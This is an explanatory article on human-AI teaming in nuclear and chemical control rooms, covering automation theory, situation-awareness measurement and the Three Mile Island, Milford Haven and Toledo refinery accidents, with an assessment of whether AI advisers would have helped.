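# Human-AI teaming in nuclear and chemical control rooms during fast-moving abnormal events

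## What operators do when a plant departs from normal

In human-AI teaming for process control, operators share the work of running a plant with artificial intelligence, usually software that diagnoses faults, recommends actions or carries them out. Nuclear power stations and chemical plants already run mostly on automatic equipment, which people supervise from a control room. An abnormal event is a departure from normal operation that needs a corrective response, and it becomes an emergency when protection equipment acts or the plant threatens to exceed its safety limits. Operators may then have minutes or hours to work out what has happened. The case for AI help rests mainly on events that leave them only minutes, and judging it requires some knowledge of what operators and existing automation already do.

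### The crew and its equipment

In the United States, the people at a reactor's controls hold personal licences. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines an operator as someone licensed to manipulate a facility's controls. Senior operators direct them. The *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), written for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the usual posts at a large plant. A shift supervisor with a senior licence stays on site whenever a unit holds fuel, and an unlicensed auxiliary operator joins the control room while the reactor runs. The crew also needs engineering advice available, either from a separate shift technical adviser or from a senior operator who fills both roles. Minimum numbers on shift date from 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the rules required one licensed person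 at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call.

On a normal shift, the crew tests equipment, adjusts power and sends auxiliary operators out to valves and pumps. In an emergency, one senior operator typically reads the operating procedure aloud, step by step, while the operators at the panels report readings and adjust the controls.

A chemical control room often has fewer people. One operator may cover a whole process unit from a bank of screens and talk by radio to colleagues outdoors. Hundreds of ordinary controllers run behind the screens. Each holds one temperature, pressure, level or flow at a target, called the set point, by moving a valve or changing a pump's speed. Operators used to do more of this themselves. In *What is a supervisory system?*, Nimmo recalls operators who adjusted set points by hand as a polymer process started up and often over-compensated, which disturbed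 the process again. From the early 1970s, computers took over such adjustments.

The protection system is separate equipment that acts automatically at fixed limits. In a reactor, it inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction and starts emergency cooling. In a chemical plant, the equivalent is the safety instrumented system, which might close the feed valves. Operators do the work that neither kind of equipment covers: choosing targets, starting and stopping machinery, finding the cause of a fault, and managing the plant after an automatic shutdown. That last task is more demanding in a nuclear plant because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, and the crew must keep it cool.

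### One upset, from controller to relief valve

Consider a vessel in which two liquids react and give off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around it, and a controller holds the mixture at 80 °C by moving a valve on the water line. (The figures here are illustrative, and real processes vary widely.)

Suppose a valve starts to stick. The controller checks the temperature about once a second and sends a stronger signal to open the valve. This works for a while, so the screen shows a normal temperature. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the trend may not become apparent until it is beyond control.

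Then the valve jams, mostly shut, and the mixture warms by one degree a minute. An alarm sounds at 85 °C, and the plant shuts down automatically at 95 °C. The operator has to notice the alarm, possibly during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. The operator can find the fault by comparing the valve's position with the signal sent to it, and can then either cut the flow of reactants or radio a colleague to open a bypass around the valve. Safety analysts compare the time available, which runs from the start of the event until action would come too late, with the time required to detect, diagnose, decide and act. If the aim is to avoid a shutdown, the time available is fifteen minutes, five of which pass before the alarm sounds.

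If the operator fails, the safety instrumented system shuts the feed valves within seconds of its own sensor reading 95 °C. If that also fails, the reaction speeds up as it warms and the pressure climbs. A spring-loaded relief valve then opens at its set pressure, typically in a fraction of a second, and vents the vessel to a flare or a catch tank. It needs no power or software. The plant loses the batch and possibly releases some of it, but the vessel should survive if the valve is large enough for the reaction.

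Engineers call this arrangement layers of protection. It works only to the extent that the layers are independent. If the controller and the safety instrumented system share a sensor, one bad reading makes both fail. The operator is the slowest of these layers and the only one that can look for a cause nobody foresaw.

Bainbridge divided the work between operators and automation according to the time available. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator thinks. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with drilled manual responses. On this reasoning, an AI adviser that needs a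 person to read and weigh its advice is useful in events that last minutes or longer but has almost no use in those that last seconds.

### Supervisory control and the four stages of help

The vessel's operator was exercising supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines this as an arrangement in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which pursues them automatically. The supervisor has six functions, which at the vessel are to plan the batch, enter the set points, monitor the controllers, discover that one has failed, intervene, and learn from the episode.

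Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also distinguished the control computer, which executes commands, from the computer-based decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice but leaves the action to the operator. Developers first built these aids for work without time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. He noted plans to install them in nuclear plants, where time stress, danger to people and financial risk occur together.

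Many designs lie between advice and full control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for choosing among them. The framework divides a task into four stages, and the designer can automate each to a different extent.

| Stage | A control-room function | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects sensor readings and brings the unusual ones to the front | Works out what they mean |
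| Analysing it | A program identifies a jammed valve as the likely cause, or projects the temperature ten minutes ahead | Decides what to do about it |
| Choosing an action | A computerised procedure recommends cutting the reactant feed | Accepts or rejects the recommendation, and acts |
| Carrying it out | A controller closes the feed valve | Monitors the result and may intervene |

The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine covers and how much authority it has. A program that lists three possible actions has less authority than one that carries out its own choice unless the operator vetoes it within a minute, though both cover the step of choosing an action.

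The framework classifies designs well, but its ability to predict behaviour is more doubtful. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, accepted the researcher David Kaber's point that models of this kind, based on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems, in which case their predictions fail to match real-life observations. Both sides wanted research to move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments.

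### Workload, awareness, trust and reliance

Comparing designs requires measuring the operator as well as the plant. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and effort. It is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. People generally complete it after the task, so it misses changes from moment to moment, a weakness that *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* raises for monitoring work at screens. If an upset is quiet for ten minutes and frantic for two, a single rating does not show how high workload rose during the two minutes that matter most.

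Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of the plant's present state, what that state means and what will happen next. These three levels come from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. At the vessel, they are the reading of 85 °C, the inference that cooling has failed, and the expectation of a shutdown in ten minutes. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews and found the definition in all of them, together with a long dispute over whether the term refers to a single thing. One critic called it a label for a variety of mental processes.

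Researchers measure it in two main ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, ask what is happening and what comes next, and compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) puts the questions while the task goes on and also times the replies. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) instead has people rate themselves afterwards. Its score is rated understanding minus the difference between the demand on attention and the supply of it:

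SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The formula helps explain why self-rated and probed awareness often disagree. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The second task cut their mean SART score from 21.5 to 18.0. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points and supply by 1.6, which together account for about 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost, while rated understanding did not change significantly. The lower score therefore mostly reflected pilots reporting that they were busier, whereas a probe would have tested whether they knew, for example, their altitude.

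A person who has missed a falling water level does not know it, so they cannot lower their self-rating to reflect it. Moens and colleagues found that most studies reported no significant correlation between SART and the probe methods, and that self-ratings tended to follow workload and confidence instead. People whose task went well may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor.

Probes have the better record, but asking questions can disturb the work. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, a variant designed for control rooms, did so in 75% of only four studies. Six of 15 studies of SPAM found that it harmed performance or added workload. None of 11 studies of SAGAT did, though some reviews call SAGAT's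 freezes intrusive.

A good situation awareness score does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised Endsley's synthesis of research on the link between awareness and performance because it selected published effects by their statistical significance, which exaggerates their size. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), still found a moderate positive association with task performance. Awareness is also related to workload, though the two are distinct. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task.

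Trust is an attitude towards a machine, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Sheridan, in *Automation*, listed what it rests on, including reliability, familiarity, understandability and a clear account of what the machine will do. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in following, checking or overriding the machine. An experimenter can count how often operators open the raw readings before they accept a diagnosis, and how often they reject it. To interpret those counts, the experimenter must know whether the diagnosis was right, because following a wrong one is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Experimenters therefore often plant errors at known points.

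Under pressure, operators' reliance on an adviser may not match their trust in it. An operator with no time to check may follow an adviser they distrust. Pressure can also reduce reliance. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

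### Bainbridge's argument

These findings fit into a larger argument, which later work on automation still takes up. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection with little thought given to support.
2. What remains is mostly monitoring, plus taking over when the automatic equipment cannot cope. Takeover comes when something is already wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter load than average.
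3. Skill depends on practice. Someone who has only watched a process for years may overcorrect it, and may be unable to tell whether the resulting swings come from the fault or from their own actions. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and classroom teaching alone does not replace it.
4. A working picture of the plant's current state takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Anyone who must take over suddenly acts on minimal information.
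5. Watching does not keep a person ready. Even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Nor can they check, in real time, a computer installed because it decides faster and on more variables than they can.

Automation leaves operators the rare, hard cases and removes the practice they need to handle them. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

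Some steps in this argument have stronger support than others. The limit on attention comes from laboratory studies of vigilance. For manual skill, Bainbridge cites comparisons of experienced and inexperienced process operators. These show that practice matters, but they do not measure how fast an experienced operator loses the benefit. She also worried that the operators of 1983 were relying on skills they had learned when control was manual, which their successors could not be expected to have. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues returned to the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), using case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persisted.

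The remedies have limits. Operators can control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, if the process allows it, or practise on a simulator. Nuclear crews have simulators that reproduce their plant's control room and let them use its actual procedures. But instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

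Automatic control takes away operators' practice in controlling the plant, and an AI that diagnoses every minor fault also takes away their practice in diagnosis. Bainbridge saw the same problem in the computer advice of her day. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who generate the actions themselves, and they get no practice in reasoning. She did not reject computer help, and cites cockpit simulator research in which an autopilot improved control in a complex environment but people did better by hand on a single simple loop. This suggests that aid is most useful when workload is high.

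### What the word "teaming" adds

"Automation" usually describes a division of tasks between machine and person. People who prefer "teaming" also want to describe how the two coordinate. The machine would show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next (called transparency), the operator could question or redirect it, and the division of work could shift as the load changed. Some of this is old advice. Bainbridge reports the finding that an operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, because otherwise the result is confusion like that in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility.

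The term also affects what researchers measure. They can test each person's awareness separately or look for the overlap between team members, called shared awareness. Moens and colleagues describe how some theorists go further and place awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays. An AI diagnosis that never reached the operator would then count as knowledge in the system, even though it would not help the operator control the vessel.

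Critics object that calling a tool a "teammate" implies that it shares the crew's goals. A human colleague wants the plant to be safe, can notice when the agreed aim no longer makes sense, and answers for the result. A diagnostic program computes an output under an objective its designers chose, and if that objective omits something the crew cares about, the program has no shared purpose to compensate for the omission. The word may also encourage trust that the program's record does not justify. In his diagrams, Sheridan distinguished a decision aid, which gives answers, from a full team member, a second human who can consult the aid and is entitled to give commands.

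Defenders of the word can reply that it sets a standard for coordination and makes no claim about a machine's motives. That is a reasonable use, but the operator and the program still bear unequal responsibility. Under the US rules that the NRC guidance accompanies, a plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it, but a person with the appropriate licence must approve the step first. That person can lose their licence over the decision, while the program that recommended the step has none.

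## Three Mile Island, where operators overrode a correct automatic response

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an emergency cooling system started automatically because the reactor was losing water. The operators cut its flow because they believed the reactor had too much water, and the core partly melted. It was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history. The accident is a good test case for what a decision aid can do because the plant's instruments provided enough evidence to correct the mistake, and the crew had more than an hour to use it.

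### The first two and a half hours

The reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. This heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. Feedwater pumps supplied the steam generators with water for the secondary circuit.

Just before 4 a.m., some of the crew were repairing the polishers, which purify the feedwater. John Kemeny, who led President Carter's commission of inquiry, called them an extremely unimportant part of the system in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979). The feedwater pumps then stopped, and the steam generators could no longer remove the core's heat. Within about ten seconds, the turbine and the reactor had shut down automatically and a relief valve had opened to limit the pressure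 in the primary circuit, all as designed.

The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Coolant poured out through it, and the control room had no direct indication of this. A panel light showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

The operators also had to deal with a second fault. Backup feedwater pumps had started automatically, but someone had left valves shut on the lines to the steam generators. An operator found the shut valves and opened them about eight minutes into the accident. The delay probably made little difference to the final damage, but the fault took up the crew's attention while more than 100 alarms were sounding.

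About two minutes after the feedwater pumps stopped, falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, the emergency system that forces water into the primary circuit, at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission regarded this as the decisive human error. It concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators, or those supervising them, had left emergency cooling running during the early stages.

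For the next hour, the four large reactor coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core, which was enough to cool it. But the steam made the pumps vibrate, and the crew, fearing damage, turned off two at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41. The steam and water then separated, and the water level in the reactor vessel fell, leaving the top of the core in steam.

A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was leaking. At 6:22 a.m., the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line. By then about a third of the coolant had escaped, and the core continued to overheat because closing the valve did not replace the lost water.

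### Why the gauge showed plenty of water

The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the primary circuit that held water with steam above it. Heaters in the water made more steam to raise the pressure, and a cold spray condensed steam to lower it. The pressure kept the water in the rest of the circuit liquid. Kemeny compared this to a pressure cooker, in which water can be far above its usual boiling point without boiling.

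The pressurizer was normally the only part of the circuit that contained steam. Every other pipe and vessel was full of water, so a shortage had to appear as a lower level in the pressurizer, and operators were trained to watch that level. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation.

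With the valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer no longer indicated how much water was in the circuit. Steam escaped from the top of the pressurizer, which lowered the pressure there and drew in water from the rest of the circuit. As the pressure continued to fall, the hot water elsewhere began to boil. Water at 305 °C is liquid at 150 atmospheres, roughly the reactor's normal pressure, but boils at about 90 atmospheres. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed still more water into the pressurizer, and the level rose even as the circuit lost water.

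The gauge therefore measured the pressurizer's water level accurately but gave a misleading impression of the reactor. That level indicated the total amount of water only while the water elsewhere stayed below its boiling point. Operators could check this by comparing the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure, but no control room display made the comparison for them.

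The operators' training made a high water level look dangerous as well as reassuring. Instructors had taught them to keep the pressurizer from "going solid", or filling completely with water. The steam at the top normally acts as a cushion because it can be compressed. Without it, a small change in temperature or in the amount of water can cause a large swing in pressure, which might damage pipes or force water through valves designed for steam. When the level climbed rapidly after injection began, the crew believed the pressurizer was going solid and reduced the flow.

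That fear was reasonable during ordinary operation, but the instructors had not explained when a more urgent concern should override it. The simulator used for training could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so the crew first encountered that combination in the real plant.

### How the first diagnosis survived

The crew's initial diagnosis was reasonable for the first few minutes, but they held it for more than two hours while evidence against it kept arriving. Psychologists call this fixation, in which people keep a first diagnosis by finding a separate explanation for each observation that does not fit.

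| Evidence | How the crew treated it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Rising pressurizer level | They had injected too much water | Combined with falling pressure, coolant was escaping and boiling |
| Valve light off | The valve had closed | The signal to open had stopped |
| Temperature above 280 °F (138 °C) in the pipe below the relief valve | The valve had leaked before the accident, and the pipe was still hot from its first opening | Hot coolant was still flowing through the pipe |
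| Water collecting in the sump of the reactor building after about 11 minutes | They did not connect it with the relief valve | Coolant had overflowed from the tank that received the valve's discharge |
| Vibrating coolant pumps | The pumps needed protection | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The pipe temperature was the most telling evidence. Under the plant's own procedure, a reading above 200 °F indicated an open valve, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew was used to high readings. Their explanation could have accounted for one hot reading shortly after the valve opened, but it became less plausible with time because a pipe behind a closed valve should cool. The crew checked the temperature on the plant computer several times without concluding that the valve was still open.

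Other evidence was hard to see because the display for the tank that collected the valve's discharge was behind the main control panels. The tank's safety disc burst about 15 minutes into the accident, and coolant then ran onto the floor of the reactor building.

The engineers and managers who joined the crew showed the same resistance. Later that morning, technicians measured temperatures above 2,000 °F (about 1,100 °C) at some points in the core. Other sensors gave implausibly low values, and managers discounted the whole set. Instruments do fail in accidents, so each decision can be defended on its own, but together the decisions preserved the belief that the core was covered.

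Hindsight makes it easy to judge the crew too harshly. The table lists the five relevant facts together, but the crew had to pick them out from hundreds of readings while dealing with the feedwater fault. The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures.

### What the accident cost

About half the core melted, and the unit never ran again. The reactor vessel and containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the usual background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose to a person at the site boundary was less than 100 millirem, at most about a year's natural background in the area.

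Studies by Columbia University, the University of Pittsburgh and others found that the accident had negligible effects on physical health. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 plaintiffs in 2003 because they had not shown they received a dose large enough to possibly cause harm. The institute represents the nuclear industry, but its account is consistent with the NRC's dose estimates.

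The financial damage was much larger. Workers first entered the reactor building in July 1980, began to remove fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990. They also processed 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water, which took until August 1993. The usual estimate of the clean-up cost is about $1 billion, excluding the value of the lost reactor and the replacement electricity. In 1990 the owner proposed to set aside $229 million for later decommissioning.

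The rest of the industry also faced closer regulation, spending on new equipment and public distrust. Utilities had already begun to cancel reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose, so the many accounts that blame the accident for the end of new orders in the United States overstate its effect.

### Two errors with unequal costs

When injection starts, the crew can err by stopping it while the reactor needs water or by letting it run when the reactor does not. The first mistake can destroy the core. With the second, the pressurizer may fill, water may damage a relief valve, and cold water can stress the hot reactor vessel, but in most cases the owner faces inspections, repairs and lost output.

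A simple calculation shows how far this should affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the reactor needs the water, *L* the loss from stopping injection when it does, and *C* the cost of continuing when it does not. Stopping has the lower expected cost only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose needless injection costs $10 million. If *L* is $1 billion, which covers only the clean-up at Three Mile Island, the threshold is about 1%, so a crew should stop injection only if they are at least 99% sure the reactor does not need it. A crew that is 95% sure would probably feel confident in their diagnosis, but they should still keep injection running.

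The formula treats throttling the flow as a single decision, but the crew could have reversed it. Throttling for five minutes would have done little harm if they had then restored the flow. The loss grew the longer they left it throttled, and it became very hard to limit after they turned off the last coolant pumps. Continuing the injection would also have been the easiest way to test their diagnosis that the system was overfull. If they were right, the pressure would have risen sharply. If it had stayed low as water poured in, a leak would have been the likely reason.

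### Would an AI adviser have prevented it?

There is a strong case that a program could have helped with diagnosis. With access to the plant's readings, it could have compared the coolant's temperature with its boiling point and found, within the first ten minutes, that the water was starting to boil. It could then have combined that result with the falling pressure, the hot discharge pipe and the water in the sump. A leak through the relief valve explains all of them, while an overfull system explains only the pressurizer level. An engineer could have programmed this reasoning in 1979 without machine learning, using standard steam tables.

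A more sophisticated system could have done worse if it had been trained on the wrong data. A fault classifier trained on data from the crew's simulator would have had no examples of a rising level with falling pressure, so it might well have matched the level to an overfilling fault. A program that treated the valve light as proof of the valve's position would have relied on the same false assumption as the crew. The plant's computer also handled extreme conditions poorly, printing question marks instead of numbers for core temperatures above 700 °F (about 370 °C).

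In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back injection. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox later urged the company to warn its customers against stopping injection too early, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. An adviser would have helped only if its developers had received the warning, and in that case the company could also have put it in the operators' procedures.

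It is harder to judge whether the crew would have listened. They decided to throttle injection only about two and a half minutes after it started. An adviser that told them to leave it alone would have contradicted their training, the level gauge and the valve light, in the middle of the alarms. They had already explained away the pipe temperature, and could have blamed a program's conclusion on a bad sensor. The observation Bainbridge cites, that people overrode a computer more often when their workload was heavy, also suggests that the crew might have dismissed the advice.

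The adviser would still have had many more chances to help after that first decision. The crew throttled injection a little before 4:05 and turned off the last coolant pumps at 5:41. During those roughly 95 minutes, they could have prevented most of the damage by closing the block valve or restoring the flow. The incoming supervisor's success shows that someone with a fresh view of the same plant could find the problem. A program would have had no earlier diagnosis to defend, and it could have suggested closing the block valve to see whether the pressure recovered. The crew could have tried this at little risk without first accepting that they were wrong.

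A well-designed AI adviser would probably have shortened the accident, but saying it would have prevented the accident is too strong. Its most useful function would have been the simple one of comparing temperature with boiling point. A better rule about when operators may stop injection would also have provided much of the benefit.

### The case for leaving operators an override

One possible response is to prevent the crew from stopping injection once it has started. This would have saved the core at Three Mile Island, but it would be dangerous as a general policy because the automatic system responds to a few measurements without identifying the cause of a change.

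A failed sensor or a sudden drop in temperature can trigger injection in a reactor that has lost no coolant. If nobody can stop the pumps, they may raise the pressure in a vessel that has just cooled rapidly, which can crack the vessel if years of radiation have made its steel brittle. Some real leaks also require the crew to reduce injection later. When a steam generator tube breaks, for instance, high pressure in the primary circuit drives radioactive water into the secondary circuit, so operators must eventually lower that pressure.

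Some of the operators' interventions during the accident were useful. An operator opened the shut valves on the backup feedwater lines, and the crew ended the leak by closing the block valve by hand. The automatic equipment was not set up to do either. Operators also stopped pumps that were automatically moving water from the reactor building to an auxiliary building with much weaker containment.

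US rules preserve this freedom even where it conflicts with a plant's licence, provided a licensed person approves, as described earlier. In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the NRC sought public comment on proposed guidance about using this permission in emergencies.

A sensible compromise is to let the crew stop injection only after they have confirmed that the coolant is well below its boiling point and that the core has a working way to lose heat. The pressurizer level alone is not enough. This rule is stricter than relying on judgement, but it still lets operators correct the automation when its sensors or assumptions are wrong.

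### What the industry changed

Conditions of that kind became central to the operating procedures that US plants adopted after the accident. Earlier emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that operators had to identify what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and then open the procedure for that event. If they got the diagnosis wrong, they followed the wrong instructions.

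Symptom-based procedures start from the state of the plant, whatever caused the event. The crew checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core is covered and cooled, whether heat has somewhere to go, and whether the containment is intact. They restore any function that is failing and can look for the cause meanwhile. At Three Mile Island, a crew following such a procedure would have seen that the coolant was boiling and restored injection, even if they still believed the relief valve was shut.

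The method reduces the need for diagnosis but does not remove it. Crews must still recognise a faulty reading, decide which problem comes first and notice when their actions are not having the expected effect. The procedure writers also have to choose the right symptoms, and a misleading sensor reading can still misdirect a crew that is following a procedure.

Regulators also required a safety parameter display system, a screen that brings together the few measurements needed to judge those functions. Plants added instruments that show how far the coolant is below its boiling point, and better indicators of relief valve position. These changes gave operators information that the Three Mile Island crew had to assemble from scattered panels or could not see at all.

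The other remedy was to add a shift technical adviser, which the NRC concluded was the preferable short-term way to bring engineering competence to the control room during an accident. The NRC gave plants some flexibility to propose alternatives, which its staff would compare with a written description of the adviser's functions. Today's crews still include the role.

The technical adviser does much of what developers now propose for AI. The adviser watches the whole plant, tests the crew's diagnosis and recommends action without handling the controls. A human adviser can walk round to a display behind the panels and ask the operators what they have seen, but also hears the crew's first explanation and may come to share it. A program that worked only from the plant's readings would avoid that influence, but it could still be wrong because of errors in those readings or gaps in its developers'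 knowledge.

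## Refinery alarm floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

Refinery operators can face a harder version of the problem at Three Mile Island. One person may supervise several process units, each with its own alarms, and because pipes connect the units, a disturbance in one soon spreads to the others. At Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, and at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, operators spent hours trying to stabilise the plant during an alarm flood. In both accidents, liquid overfilled a drum in a gas system, escaped and ignited. An earlier shutdown would have prevented the harm.

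### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm hit the Texaco refinery on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and the storm disrupted several other units. The operators shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The explosion happened about five hours later.

The fault was in the debutaniser, a column that separates butane from petrol. Its liquid outlet valve had jammed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, the pressure rose, and relief valves vented the column towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. The vented material passed through a knock-out drum on the way, which catches liquid so that only gas reaches the flame. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that corrosion had weakened.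 The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

The evidence available to the operators was scattered. In the summary of its investigation, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists control screens that gave no overview of the process and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. An overview could have compared the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out. If liquid enters a column for hours and none leaves, the column must be filling, regardless of what the screen shows about its valve.

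The refinery had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommends that a critical high-level alarm on a flare drum should promptly start emptying the drum, fast enough to prevent an overflow. It also recommends a written response for every alarm and no more alarms than one operator can monitor.

HSE's list of failings includes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have stopped the cracker at any time that morning, which would have cut off the debutaniser's feed. The best cue to do so was the repeated venting to the flare, which meant their corrections were not working. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

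### Toledo, 20 September 2022

The sequence of events at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo began almost 24 hours before the fire. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed it in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

The refinery's crude tower boiled oil and separated it into products. The lightest, a flammable liquid called naphtha, condensed along with some water in a drum connected to the top of the tower. During maintenance that summer, the refinery had fitted a new water-level gauge to the drum. Water would overflow into the naphtha when the new gauge read 69%, a level the old gauge would have shown as 100%, but nobody had told the operators. On the evening of 19 September, an operator partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another unit. The reading climbed to 69% and stayed there, so the level looked stable,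 but water was overflowing into the naphtha.

The water upset the gas plant downstream, which pushed extra liquid into the naphtha hydrotreater. After 7 a.m. a relief valve there began to open and close so violently that one operator compared it to a jackhammer. At 7:48 the crew outside asked to bypass that section. The control room coordinator agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier, too close to the bypass valve for anyone to reach it. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped, but the crew sprayed it with water and it did not ignite.

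The operators shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant, but kept the crude tower running. Its naphtha could now go only to a storage tank, through a valve too small for the surges that followed. The tower exceeded its pressure limits 11 times on the day shift, and its high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours.

Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers met and considered shutting the tower down or putting it into "hot circulation", in which the plant stops taking in crude and recirculates oil at a lower furnace temperature. They decided to do neither. One participant wrote an email summarising what they had agreed but never sent it, and CSB investigators found no evidence that anyone told the night shift.

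The night shift's regular operator had worked alone at the console for less than a month, so a second operator with six years' experience came in to help. Shortly before 5 p.m., one of them began to cut the light crude, which made up about a third of the feed, to reduce the flow of naphtha. A pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude. The sudden change upset the tower about 40 minutes later, and the level in the overhead drum rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes.

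The operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and trip it, which would shut down another unit. One of them opened a valve to store naphtha in the idle gas plant. Neither knew that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of the plant's main column. The column filled about 14 minutes later, and naphtha ran through the gas bypass, which was still open, into the drum that supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces.

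That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. An operator noticed it and radioed the outside crew six or seven minutes later, asking them to drain the drum as fast as they could. Naphtha reached a furnace at 6:20. At 6:27 the coordinator ordered the whole refinery to shut down.

Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed to finish draining the drum. They may have believed, as their colleagues did, that it held a nonflammable water-based solution. From about 6:32 they opened valves that released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46, and both men died of their burns. An operator found the source of the naphtha and closed the valve at 7:04.

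The CSB put the property damage, including lost use of the refinery, at about $597 million. The workplace safety regulator proposed penalties of $156,250.

### When a shutdown would have worked

The refinery's new owner later wrote a procedure with pressure limits at which operators must shut the tower down or put it into circulation. The CSB concluded that operators following this procedure would have stopped the tower before noon, more than six hours before the fire. The afternoon meeting was another opportunity to stop it, but by 6:27 it was too late to keep naphtha out of the fuel system.

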